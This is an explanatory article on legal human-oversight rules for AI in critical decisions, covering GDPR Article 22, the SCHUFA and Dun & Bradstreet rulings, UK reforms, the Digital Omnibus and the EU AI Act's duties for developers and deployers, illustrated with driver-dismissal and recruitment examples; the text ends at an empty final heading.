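# Human oversight requirements for AI in critical decisions and the accountability of developers and deployers

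## What a critical decision is and who takes part in it

Human oversight requirements are legal and policy rules that require a person to make, check or be able to reverse a decision involving an AI system. They apply mainly to critical decisions, which are those that seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, income or rights. Lawmakers have written or proposed such rules for welfare benefits, medical cover, hiring and firing, and the use of force.

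Firing a worker is one example of a critical decision. A parcel company buys software that scores its drivers every week on speed, absences and customer complaints. One driver's score falls below the company's cut-off. A regional manager opens the driver's file, sees the score and a recommendation to dismiss him, and approves it. The driver gets a dismissal letter that afternoon.

The developer (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act) builds the system or puts it on the market. It knows what data went into the software and how often it erred in testing, and it controls the design, including what appears on the manager's screen. But it has never met the driver and may not know that the parcel company treats a low score as grounds for dismissal. The parcel company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It chose the cut-off and decides how many files a manager must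 clear in a day, but it may understand very little of how the software calculates the score. The manager is the human reviewer. She sees the score and perhaps some of the data behind it, and she may know the driver, but how much she controls depends on whether her employer would tolerate a refusal. The driver is the affected person. He may be the only one who knows that his van's scanner broke during his slow week, but he controls nothing until the letter arrives. Knowledge and control are split among these four parties, and most oversight rules try to bring them closer together.

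Firing someone is clearly a critical decision, but other cases are harder to classify, and lawmakers have defined the category in two ways. One is to describe the effect on the person. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive did this, covering decisions that have legal effects on someone or "significantly" affect them. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, took legal effects to be changes in a person's rights or duties, and thought that other effects had to be both adverse and more than trivial. Sending someone a sales brochure would probably not qualify, but a psychometric test after which no applicant gets a job could, even though it leaves the applicants' situation unchanged. The other way is to list uses, which is easier to apply but misses uses the drafters did not think of. An annex to the AI Act contains such a list. One entry, quoted in *AllotNet* (2026), a project on the allocation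 of humanitarian aid, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance.

### Where the person stands in the process

Human reviewers are usually described as "in" or "on" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think these spatial terms obscure a causal difference. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An older scale of automation levels makes this difference look like a small step, from level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. But if the system proposes dismissing a driver while the parcel company's manager is on holiday, the driver keeps his job at level 5 and loses it at level 6.

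A gate can prevent harm in any decision, including those nobody would have thought to check, because it operates before the decision takes effect. A switch prevents harm only if the watcher notices in time. For Baum and Laux, the test is whether the person can still act before the decision takes effect, whether that leaves minutes or days. A supervisor who reviews a batch of pending dismissals on Friday, before the letters go out, can save a job, while one who reads the log on Monday can only adjust the system for the next drivers. Where a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, as with a car's emergency braking, a person can still set limits beforehand, such as the distance at which the brakes come on.

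Review on request happens later, when the affected person contests the decision and a person reconsiders it. Unless the employer holds the dismissal until the review ends, the review can repair harm but not prevent it. The driver may get his job back, perhaps with the lost pay, but not the flat he gave up in the meantime. Review on request also helps only people who know they can complain and do so. Its advantage is that it can bring in new information, and it may be the first time anyone considers the broken scanner.

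A person can hold any of these positions without thinking about the decision, so the term "meaningful human involvement" is used for participation by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. A manager who must click "approve" on every dismissal, and does so without looking, is in the loop but is not overseeing the decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people assigned to the task monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. Under this definition, their work is judged by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues also expect several people to share the work. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance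 officer can order retraining.

The parcel company's manager fits this scheme awkwardly because she is part of the process she is supposed to check. Baum and Laux accept that sometimes nobody else is available. They treat the double role as a design problem and suggest, among other remedies, adding another overseer who is independent of the front line and looks at patterns across many decisions.

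If the firing turns out to be wrong, people who ask who answers for it may mean accountability, liability or moral responsibility. Accountability is having to explain and answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a director, a regulator or a court. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or pay a penalty, and a company can incur it even if no single employee behaved badly. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which on most theories depends on what a person knew and could have done. The company may owe the driver money and his colleagues may blame the manager, even though nobody has to explain the cut-off.

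### Why require a person at all

Lawmakers who require human oversight seldom explain what the person is supposed to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine possible roles, including correcting errors and stopping a system in an emergency. It argues that unless lawmakers choose a role, nobody can tell whether adding the person worked. The arguments for including a person in critical decisions rest mostly on four reasons.

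The simplest reason to require a human is that people catch errors. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study built on public algorithm registers, follows a hypothetical case through Avola, a Dutch system that supports caseworkers who decide on benefits. In this case, a check against government records fails because the records are out of date. According to the register, a caseworker has the final say, but if the caseworker misses the error, someone who qualifies for benefits doesn't get them. Requiring a human for this reason assumes that people check machines well, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, counts against that assumption.

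Respect for the person being judged would still be a reason for human involvement even if the software never made mistakes. According to Bygrave, the European Commission worried in 1990 that institutions would make decisions about people from their "data shadow" alone and leave them no way to influence the result. Bygrave suggested that being judged by a machine might itself be a significant effect, at least where the person had no reason to expect it. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from dignity that humans should keep the final say, or at least a review, in fields such as credit, health care, employment and criminal justice. The argument leaves open how much involvement dignity requires. A hurried manager who never speaks to the driver hardly seems to show him more respect than the software did.

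Unusual cases call for discretion. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to or generalisation from previous cases. Software that scores drivers by the pattern of earlier drivers mostly generalises, so making it more accurate would not provide individual justice. A driver who lost an hour because he stopped to help at a road accident wants someone to consider the reason for the delay. Such judgments are less consistent, since another manager may not excuse the same delay.

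Last, people want someone to hold responsible. Nobody can reprimand software, and the Commission feared in 1992 that decision-makers would give too much weight to results that looked objective and so abdicate their responsibilities. But naming a human may not solve this problem. Green (2021) argues that in government, oversight rules let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for what their algorithms do. He would require agencies to justify the algorithm and the proposed oversight in advance, with empirical evidence for the oversight, and to submit the justification to democratic review. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns that the human reviewer can become a scapegoat, because such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control.

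An oversight arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A manager who listens to the driver for an hour but cannot see the data behind the score treats him decently but may still miss the mistake. Statisticians who audit thousands of scores will find faults that no manager could, but they will never meet the drivers. A compulsory signature identifies someone to blame, even if the signer had only forty seconds to review each file.

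The rule behind *AllotNet* shows how specific a choice among these purposes can be. The software may build a queue for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. This directs reviewers' time to decisions where a mistake would deny someone aid. The rule does less for an applicant whom the software places at the end of a very long queue.

### From the French law of 1978 to AI

The requirement is older than most of the technology it now applies to. French senators adopted the final text of a data law, the *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (Sénat, 1977), on 21 December 1977. Article 2 prohibited courts from basing any decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. It also prohibited administrative and private decisions of that kind from having such a profile as their *only* basis, so an employer or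 a benefits office could use one as long as the decision had another basis too. Article 3 gave everyone a right to know and contest the data and the reasoning behind automated results used against them. The text became law on 6 January 1978, as confirmed in the *1er rapport annuel 1978 1980* of CNIL, the data protection authority that the law created.

Bygrave counted less than a handful of countries with similar provisions before 1995, and named Portugal (1991) and Spain (1992) besides France. The European Commission included the idea in its drafts for a directive. According to its 1992 commentary, an employer would violate the principle by rejecting a job-seeker solely on the results of a computerised psychological evaluation. Data processing could aid the decision, but human judgment had to play a part.

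The version that became law is Article 15 of the European Union's Data Protection Directive (1995). It required member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of data meant to evaluate personal aspects, if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected them. The first example of a personal aspect in the text is "his performance at work". Such a decision was allowed under a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if there were suitable safeguards, such as a chance to put their point of view. A statute could also authorise the decision if it laid down safeguards. A company that fired drivers under the contract exception would have needed the safeguards, because the drivers had not asked to be fired.

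Bygrave admired the principle behind Article 15 but doubted its drafting. The right applied only if a decision had serious enough effects and was based solely on automated processing of data that evaluated the person, so it failed if any one condition was missing. Read strictly, the word "solely" would leave the right covering nothing, since humans write the programs. He proposed that a decision still counts as automated when a person formally makes it but nobody actively assesses the machine's result. On that reading, the manager's click would not take the firing outside Article 15. Member states could also choose how to deliver the right. Belgium prohibited such decisions, whereas Norway left it to individuals to object.

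*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that once a regulation exempted systems in which a human played some part, organisations had good reason to claim that a human was in the loop and to be vague about what that person did.

Bygrave quotes an employment code of practice that the International Labour Office had drafted by 1997. Under the code, decisions about a worker should not be based solely on automated processing of that worker's data, and electronic monitoring data should not be the only factor in evaluating performance. But he found little interest in legislation outside Europe. The data-transfer agreement that the EU reached with the United States in 2000 omitted the principle, as did the privacy bills then before the Canadian and Australian parliaments.

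Twenty years later, Huq (2020) wrote in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the idea was established in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the Directive, and that American law was moving the same way, especially in criminal justice. He also noted that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. Legislators in US states have since taken up the firing case, for instance in California's SB 947. Terms such as "human in the loop" also have a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons.

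Article 14 of the 2024 AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Baum and Laux contrast this with the older European rule, which, as worded, depends only on whether a human was present in the chain of decision. They think a well-prepared person with the power to intervene may protect people better than someone who takes part in every case but gives only perfunctory approval.

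### What outsiders cannot see

Whether any of this works in a given case depends on information held inside organisations. The driver has a letter, but he does not know how long the manager looked at his file, whether the company reprimands managers who overrule the score, or what the developer's tests showed about drivers on rural routes. The European Union's 1995 Directive gave people a right to know the logic of automated decisions about them. A recital added that this right must not harm trade secrets, but also that people could not be refused all information. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe similar obstacles, including trade secrecy, confidential training data and systems too complex for humans to monitor. Public registers do not necessarily provide the missing information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* lists, among other weak points, an impact assessment that does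 not report error metrics or performance.

The people who do know are the developer's engineers, the staff who set the cut-off and the managers who approve the dismissals. Any of them who reports wrongdoing or danger to a superior, an authority or the public is a whistleblower and risks retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment for the report. A manager might disclose, for example, that she approves two hundred dismissals a week without opening the files. The driver could not have found this out, and the company's own description of its "human in the loop" would probably omit it.

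## Limits on fully automated decisions in EU and UK data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, directly succeeds Article 15 of the 1995 Directive. The article, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data. In the fired driver's case, the controller is the parcel company.

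### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Dismissing the driver is a decision with a legal effect because it ends his contract. If the software gave him shorter routes instead, his contract might stay the same, but a large enough loss of pay could still count as similarly significant. Under the Directive, the processing also had to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work. Article 22 drops that requirement, and profiling, which is automated evaluation of this kind, is only one example of what it covers.

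If the conditions hold, the company needs one of three exceptions, and none of them suits a dismissal. One covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, but a dismissal ends a contract. In guidelines of 2018, the European data protection authorities also read "necessary" narrowly, saying that automation is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method exists. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist, but a regional manager can easily read one driver's file.

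Explicit consent is another exception, but consent must be freely given, and a driver who fears for his job can hardly refuse. The last exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the same law protects the person's rights and interests. Benefits offices are more likely than parcel companies to have such a law to rely on.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let a person who asks obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or union membership, which a controller may use for these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A score that counts sick days probably falls under these limits.

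### The weakness of "solely"

A company can avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. If a manager really decides whether to fire a worker, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, and lawmakers intended to exempt such cases. But a company can claim the same exemption for a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it.

The 2018 guidelines reject that claim. Under them, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Bygrave had proposed a similar reading of the Directive. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the driver has no information beyond his letter.

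In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

Even when read in good faith, the word "solely" makes the protection of Article 22 all or nothing. If software does nine-tenths of the work, but a conscientious manager spends five minutes on each file and sometimes rejects the software's recommendation, her involvement is meaningful and Article 22 does not apply. The person affected then loses all of its protections, including the rights to be heard and to contest the result. Some US state laws set a lower threshold, with terms such as "primarily" or "materially influence", and the AI Act's oversight duties do not depend on whether a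 decision is solely automated.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the lawyers Boardman and Lölfing describe how the dispute began. A woman, called OQ in the judgment, failed to get credit after SCHUFA had supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it refused to explain, citing trade secrets. When a data protection authority rejected her complaint, she went to court, and the German judges asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

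The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only prepared decisions and that lenders took them. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused loans in nearly all cases where the score was low. Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, producing it was already a decision with a significant effect, and SCHUFA itself had to comply with Article 22. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies unless an exception does, so nobody has to invoke it first.

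The Court was mainly worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender had taken a decision, only the lender would have had to explain the logic to OQ, and it probably did not know the logic. SCHUFA knew the logic but would not have had to explain it, so the Court placed the duty on SCHUFA. The driver-scoring case has a similar split, since the developer knows how the software works but the parcel company controls the decision.

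Boardman and Lölfing think the judgment rests on a questionable premise. In their experience, credit bureaus' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors too, and a score that is only one of several factors would fall outside Article 22. They also reject the view of some regulators and commentators that the ruling applies to AI-based decision systems in general. Their point about contracts seems weaker than their point about scope, because a clause requiring lenders to consider other factors is poor evidence that they do, and the German court had described what actually happened to applicants with low scores. But the ruling does leave credit bureaus in an odd position, because their legal duties depend on how heavily lenders rely on the score, which the bureaus may not know.

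The reasoning makes it much harder for a company to avoid the limits on automated decisions by having a person nominally approve them. If the regional manager approves 199 of every 200 dismissals that the software recommends, the driver's lawyer can argue that the recommendation was itself the decision. The approval rate alone would not prove this, since a careful manager with good software might also agree almost every time, so the lawyer would also need to know how long she spent on each file and what she could see. A developer that sells the software but doesn't process drivers' data for its own purposes is probably not a controller, and so remains outside the ruling.

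### The right to an explanation

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know how the software reached it. The GDPR therefore entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak.

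The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data to reach this result. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome. The driver, for example, might learn that he would have stayed above the cut-off with four fewer late parcels a week. He could then point out that his broken scanner had marked six parcels late.

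A company can no longer withhold an explanation just by invoking trade secrets either. It has to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law may not rule out access to such information in general. This goes well beyond the 1995 Directive's recital on trade secrets. But the right to an explanation is secure only for decisions covered by Article 22, so the dispute over what counts as a "solely" automated decision also affects whether the driver gets his explanation.

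### The United Kingdom moves to permission

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been in force since 5 February 2026 and are part of the UK version of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

Article 22A of the UK GDPR treats a decision as solely automated when nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling. Someone who approves an output without reading it is therefore not meaningfully involved under the statute itself, whereas in the EU that result depends on guidelines and case law.

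However, falling under the UK rule has milder consequences. An EU controller must find an exception before it automates a significant decision, whereas a UK controller generally needs only an ordinary legal ground for using the data and four safeguards. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. UK data protection law would therefore allow the parcel company to let the software dismiss the driver with no manager involved, although he could still sue for unfair dismissal.

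Parliament kept tighter limits for sensitive data. A controller may automate a significant decision based even partly on such data in only two situations. In the first, the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the data behind the decision. In the second, there is a substantial public interest, and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the driver's score included sick leave, the parcel company would struggle to meet either condition. Controllers also may not automate significant decisions by relying on a new legal ground that the Act created for listed purposes such as preventing crime.

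The case for the UK approach is that most automated decisions are routine. Companies can automate them without having to argue that they are necessary for a contract, and people who think a decision is wrong can still have a human review it. The case against it is that review on request can come too late, because Article 22C sets no deadline and does not require a company to suspend a dismissal in the meantime. Ministers could add such requirements by regulation. Under Article 22D, they can also specify whether a given kind of human involvement counts as meaningful, so a future government could tighten the test or accept a cursory check. Both houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

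Until ministers act, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is the main interpreter of these terms. On 31 March 2026 it published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for organisations that plan to automate significant decisions with tools they build or buy. The draft treats a decision as "solely" automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and has a new section on the safeguards. It also discusses when an organisation can rely on its "legitimate interests", a flexible ground with no equivalent among the EU's three exceptions. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026. It will inform the ICO's planned statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

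The regulator has also studied the recruitment tools of more than 30 employers. Hiring is a good test of the new definition because a person nearly always makes the final choice. Suppose software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. She is meaningfully involved in choosing among those 50, but nobody has considered the other 1,950. If their rejection is a significant decision, it is solely automated, and each of them should be able to have a human review it. An employer that treats hiring as a single decision with a human at the end could easily overlook this.

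### The EU's proposal to loosen Article 22

The EU has been considering a smaller move in the same direction. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify EU data law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes the Commission's new wording for Article 22. It lists the conditions under which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing", replacing the right not to be subject to such decisions. The three exceptions stay, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

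The Commission's stated aim is legal certainty. On the narrow reading of "necessary", a bank that could hire clerks to read loan applications may never be able to rely on the contract exception, even if its customers want an answer within a minute. Opponents can reply that the narrow reading makes companies consider whether a person should decide. Without it, the exception could cover any decision a company finds convenient to automate, and only people who request human intervention would get it.

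The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the rewording in its February 2026 draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By April the Council had partly restored the amendment in a different form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and the language of a right. The looser reading of necessity moved to a recital, the part of an EU law that explains its articles. According to the recital, a company does not have to show that only a machine could have taken the decision.

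This compromise annoyed supporters of reform. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was cutting text from the statute, adding to the recitals and giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. He has a point about the regulators' power, since recitals guide interpretation but do not bind as articles do. Still, the recital contains much of what the Commission wanted, and a court that followed it would probably reach the same result in the bank's case. The driver would lose the argument that a manager could have read his file, but could still argue that firing him was not necessary for performing his contract.

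Another part of the package could matter more to workers. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse requests for access to personal data, or charge for them, when people abuse this right for purposes other than protecting their data. A driver who wants his data to fight a dismissal might fall into that category. The Council of the EU's February draft would instead require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, and its May draft kept this requirement. A European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights, according to Turki (2026) in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

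The governments had planned to settle their position in June 2026, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account of the talks by the industry association AAVIT. They reached agreement on 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concentrates on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies and does not mention Article 22, so the spring drafts remain the best guide to what the governments want on that article.

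The European Parliament has yet to take a position. In June, two of its committees issued a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only then. In March, the EU's heads of government called for agreement on the simplification measures by the end of 2026. Article 22 still applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

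## The EU AI Act's duties to build in and staff human oversight

The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible and the deployer to provide people to carry it out. These duties apply however much of the decision the software makes, whereas a company can usually avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions by giving a person a real part in them.

Recruitment shows how these duties fit together. Suppose a software firm sells a supermarket chain a tool that scores 2,000 job applications so that a recruiter reads only the top 50, much as in the earlier hiring example.

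### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, and migration.

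Whether a system is on the list depends on the purpose its developer intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The supermarket's tool is on the list because its developer sells it for selecting applicants. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft interprets the employment uses broadly, based on what a system does.

The recruiter's involvement doesn't change this. The European Commission reasons that a person's participation cannot alter what a system is for, so it doesn't affect whether the use is listed. A developer therefore cannot make its tool low-risk by telling customers that a human must approve the results.

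Developers can claim an exemption for a system that does only minor work on a listed use, which means performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. Human involvement can support the claim only as evidence of how small the system's task is. Software that files applications by the job applied for could probably qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably could not, because the label influences what the recruiter thinks of them.

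The developer decides whether its system qualifies, under the supervision of national authorities. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants is profiling. The draft applies this rule even to a tool that checks whether recruiters depart from company policy, if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Splitting a tool into one module that reads applications and another that ranks them would not help the developer, since the Commission would assess the two as one system.

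The Commission's draft guidelines date from 19 May 2026, and even the final version will not bind courts. But Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, expects regulators to start from the Commission's interpretation. In its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, it reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by 24 November, when Uuk (2026) summarized the Commission's latest work on the Act in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

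### What the developer must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the central rule on oversight, as amended in July 2026. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. An obvious misuse of the recruitment tool is to treat a low score as a rejection.

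The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build a screen that shows why an application scored badly, and instruct the supermarket chain to have a recruiter read a sample of low-scoring applications. The instruction costs the developer almost nothing, but it works only if the chain pays for the recruiter's time.

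Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it for anomalies. The recruiter would need to know, for example, that the tool handled career breaks badly in testing. She must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean that an applicant did better than 70% of the others, or that they have an estimated 70% chance of staying for a year, and she would treat the two differently.

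The developer must also enable her to remain aware of automation bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy this, although she could know about the bias and still not resist it. She must be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, or not use the system at all. She must also be able to stop the system safely. For the recruitment tool, a stop button might pause the automatic rejection emails.

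Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes systems that compare faces in camera footage with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. No other rule in the article sets a number of reviewers or requires their approval before a deployer acts.

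However, a wide exception lifts the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. The practical argument is that an officer working alone at night may have to act on a match within seconds. But the exception is not limited to emergencies, and it covers fields where a false match can get someone arrested or turned away at a border.

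### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the supermarket chain's own duties once it uses the tool. The chain must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The recruiter would lack authority if she needed her manager's permission to interview someone with a low score. The article does not define support, but a recruiter with no time to open the files is unlikely to have enough.

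A more general duty to train staff has become weaker. From February 2025, the Act required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, now requires them only to take measures that support this understanding. The Act still sets a stricter requirement for staff who oversee high-risk systems.

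The chain must use the tool according to the developer's instructions and monitor how it works. To the extent that the chain controls the input data, it must also make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It might have such a reason if, for example, the recruiter notices that nearly everyone who trained abroad gets a low score.

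If there is a serious incident, the chain must immediately tell the developer, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could be one. Article 87 protects some workers who report breaches themselves.

If the chain controls the tool's automatic logs, it must also keep them for at least six months, or longer if the tool's purpose requires it. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Although the tool only assists the recruiter, the chain must also tell applicants that they are subject to it, but does not have to tell them their scores.

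Police who use biometric identification on recorded footage to search for a suspect must also generally request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, either from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. This ban offers some protection where the two-person check does not apply, but one officer's confirmation may be enough to satisfy it.

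### Where a duty can fall between them

Suppose the developer's instructions tell employers to "periodically review a sample" of low-scoring applications. The supermarket chain must implement this oversight measure but is free to organise its own resources. It has the recruiter read ten of the 1,950 applications that she would otherwise never open. If the tool wrongly gave low scores to 40 of the 1,950, a random sample of ten would miss all 40 about four times in five. A regulator could find that this is not effective oversight, but the developer can point to its instructions and the chain to its review, even though neither had to work out how large a sample was needed.

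Monitoring has a similar weakness, because the chain learns how well the people it hired perform but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. The developer may not learn even how the hired people perform. Article 26 ties the chain's monitoring to the developer's instructions, so if those are vague, the monitoring will probably produce little that could help the developer find a fault.

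Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A recruitment agency that resells the tool under its own brand would become the developer in law, although a contract may divide the work differently. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these cases.

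A company could easily change a system's purpose by accident. Instead of buying the recruitment tool, a manager at the supermarket chain might ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank the 2,000 applications. If the chatbot was not already high-risk, this use would make it so, and the chain would have to meet the developer's duties for a system whose design it does not control.

The chatbot's original developer must normally help, and the July amendments spell out that this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use might therefore leave the chain with all of the duties but no right to the developer's help.

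Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company that excludes high-risk uses in its terms cannot rely on the exclusion if its sales material or examples promote those uses. The Commission would treat its product as high-risk from the start. A chatbot company that advertises how quickly its product sorts CVs would therefore have the developer's duties itself. If the company's advertising never mentions hiring, the chain is in a much weaker position.

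More companies than these two may be involved. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. The recruitment tool may use a language model from one company and a program that reads diplomas from another. Article 25 requires the tool's developer to agree in writing with such suppliers on the information and access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. If the diploma reader is free and open-source and misreads foreign certificates, its supplier has no duty under this article to tell anyone.

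### Assessing the impact and explaining the decision

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a system will affect fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe in that written assessment how they will carry out human oversight. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists these deployers as public bodies, providers of public services, and financial companies that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk in some kinds of insurance.

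The supermarket chain is not on the list, but a public hospital that bought the same tool to recruit nurses would have to do the assessment, even though applicants to both face much the same risks. CECU criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The limit is presumably meant to spare employers the cost, since many are small and would have little to add to what the developer told them. But that reason would justify exempting small employers better than it justifies exempting most private employers.

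In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission announced a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version and notify the authority of the results. The amended *Article 27* lets them reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. This saves work, but it could encourage deployers to copy a data security document that contains little about who checks the decisions.

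Article 86 also lets a rejected applicant ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* applies this right to decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

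The right to an explanation also covers decisions that are not solely automated, which fills part of the gap left by Article 22 of the GDPR. An applicant whom the recruiter considered and turned down can still ask for an explanation, as can the parcel driver whose manager read his file with care. However, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical impact because it remains secondary to the GDPR's and applies only to high-risk systems. The deployer may also understand little of how the software works. The supermarket chain might be able to explain that the score decided which applications the recruiter read, but not why one applicant scored 41.

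### Penalties and postponed dates

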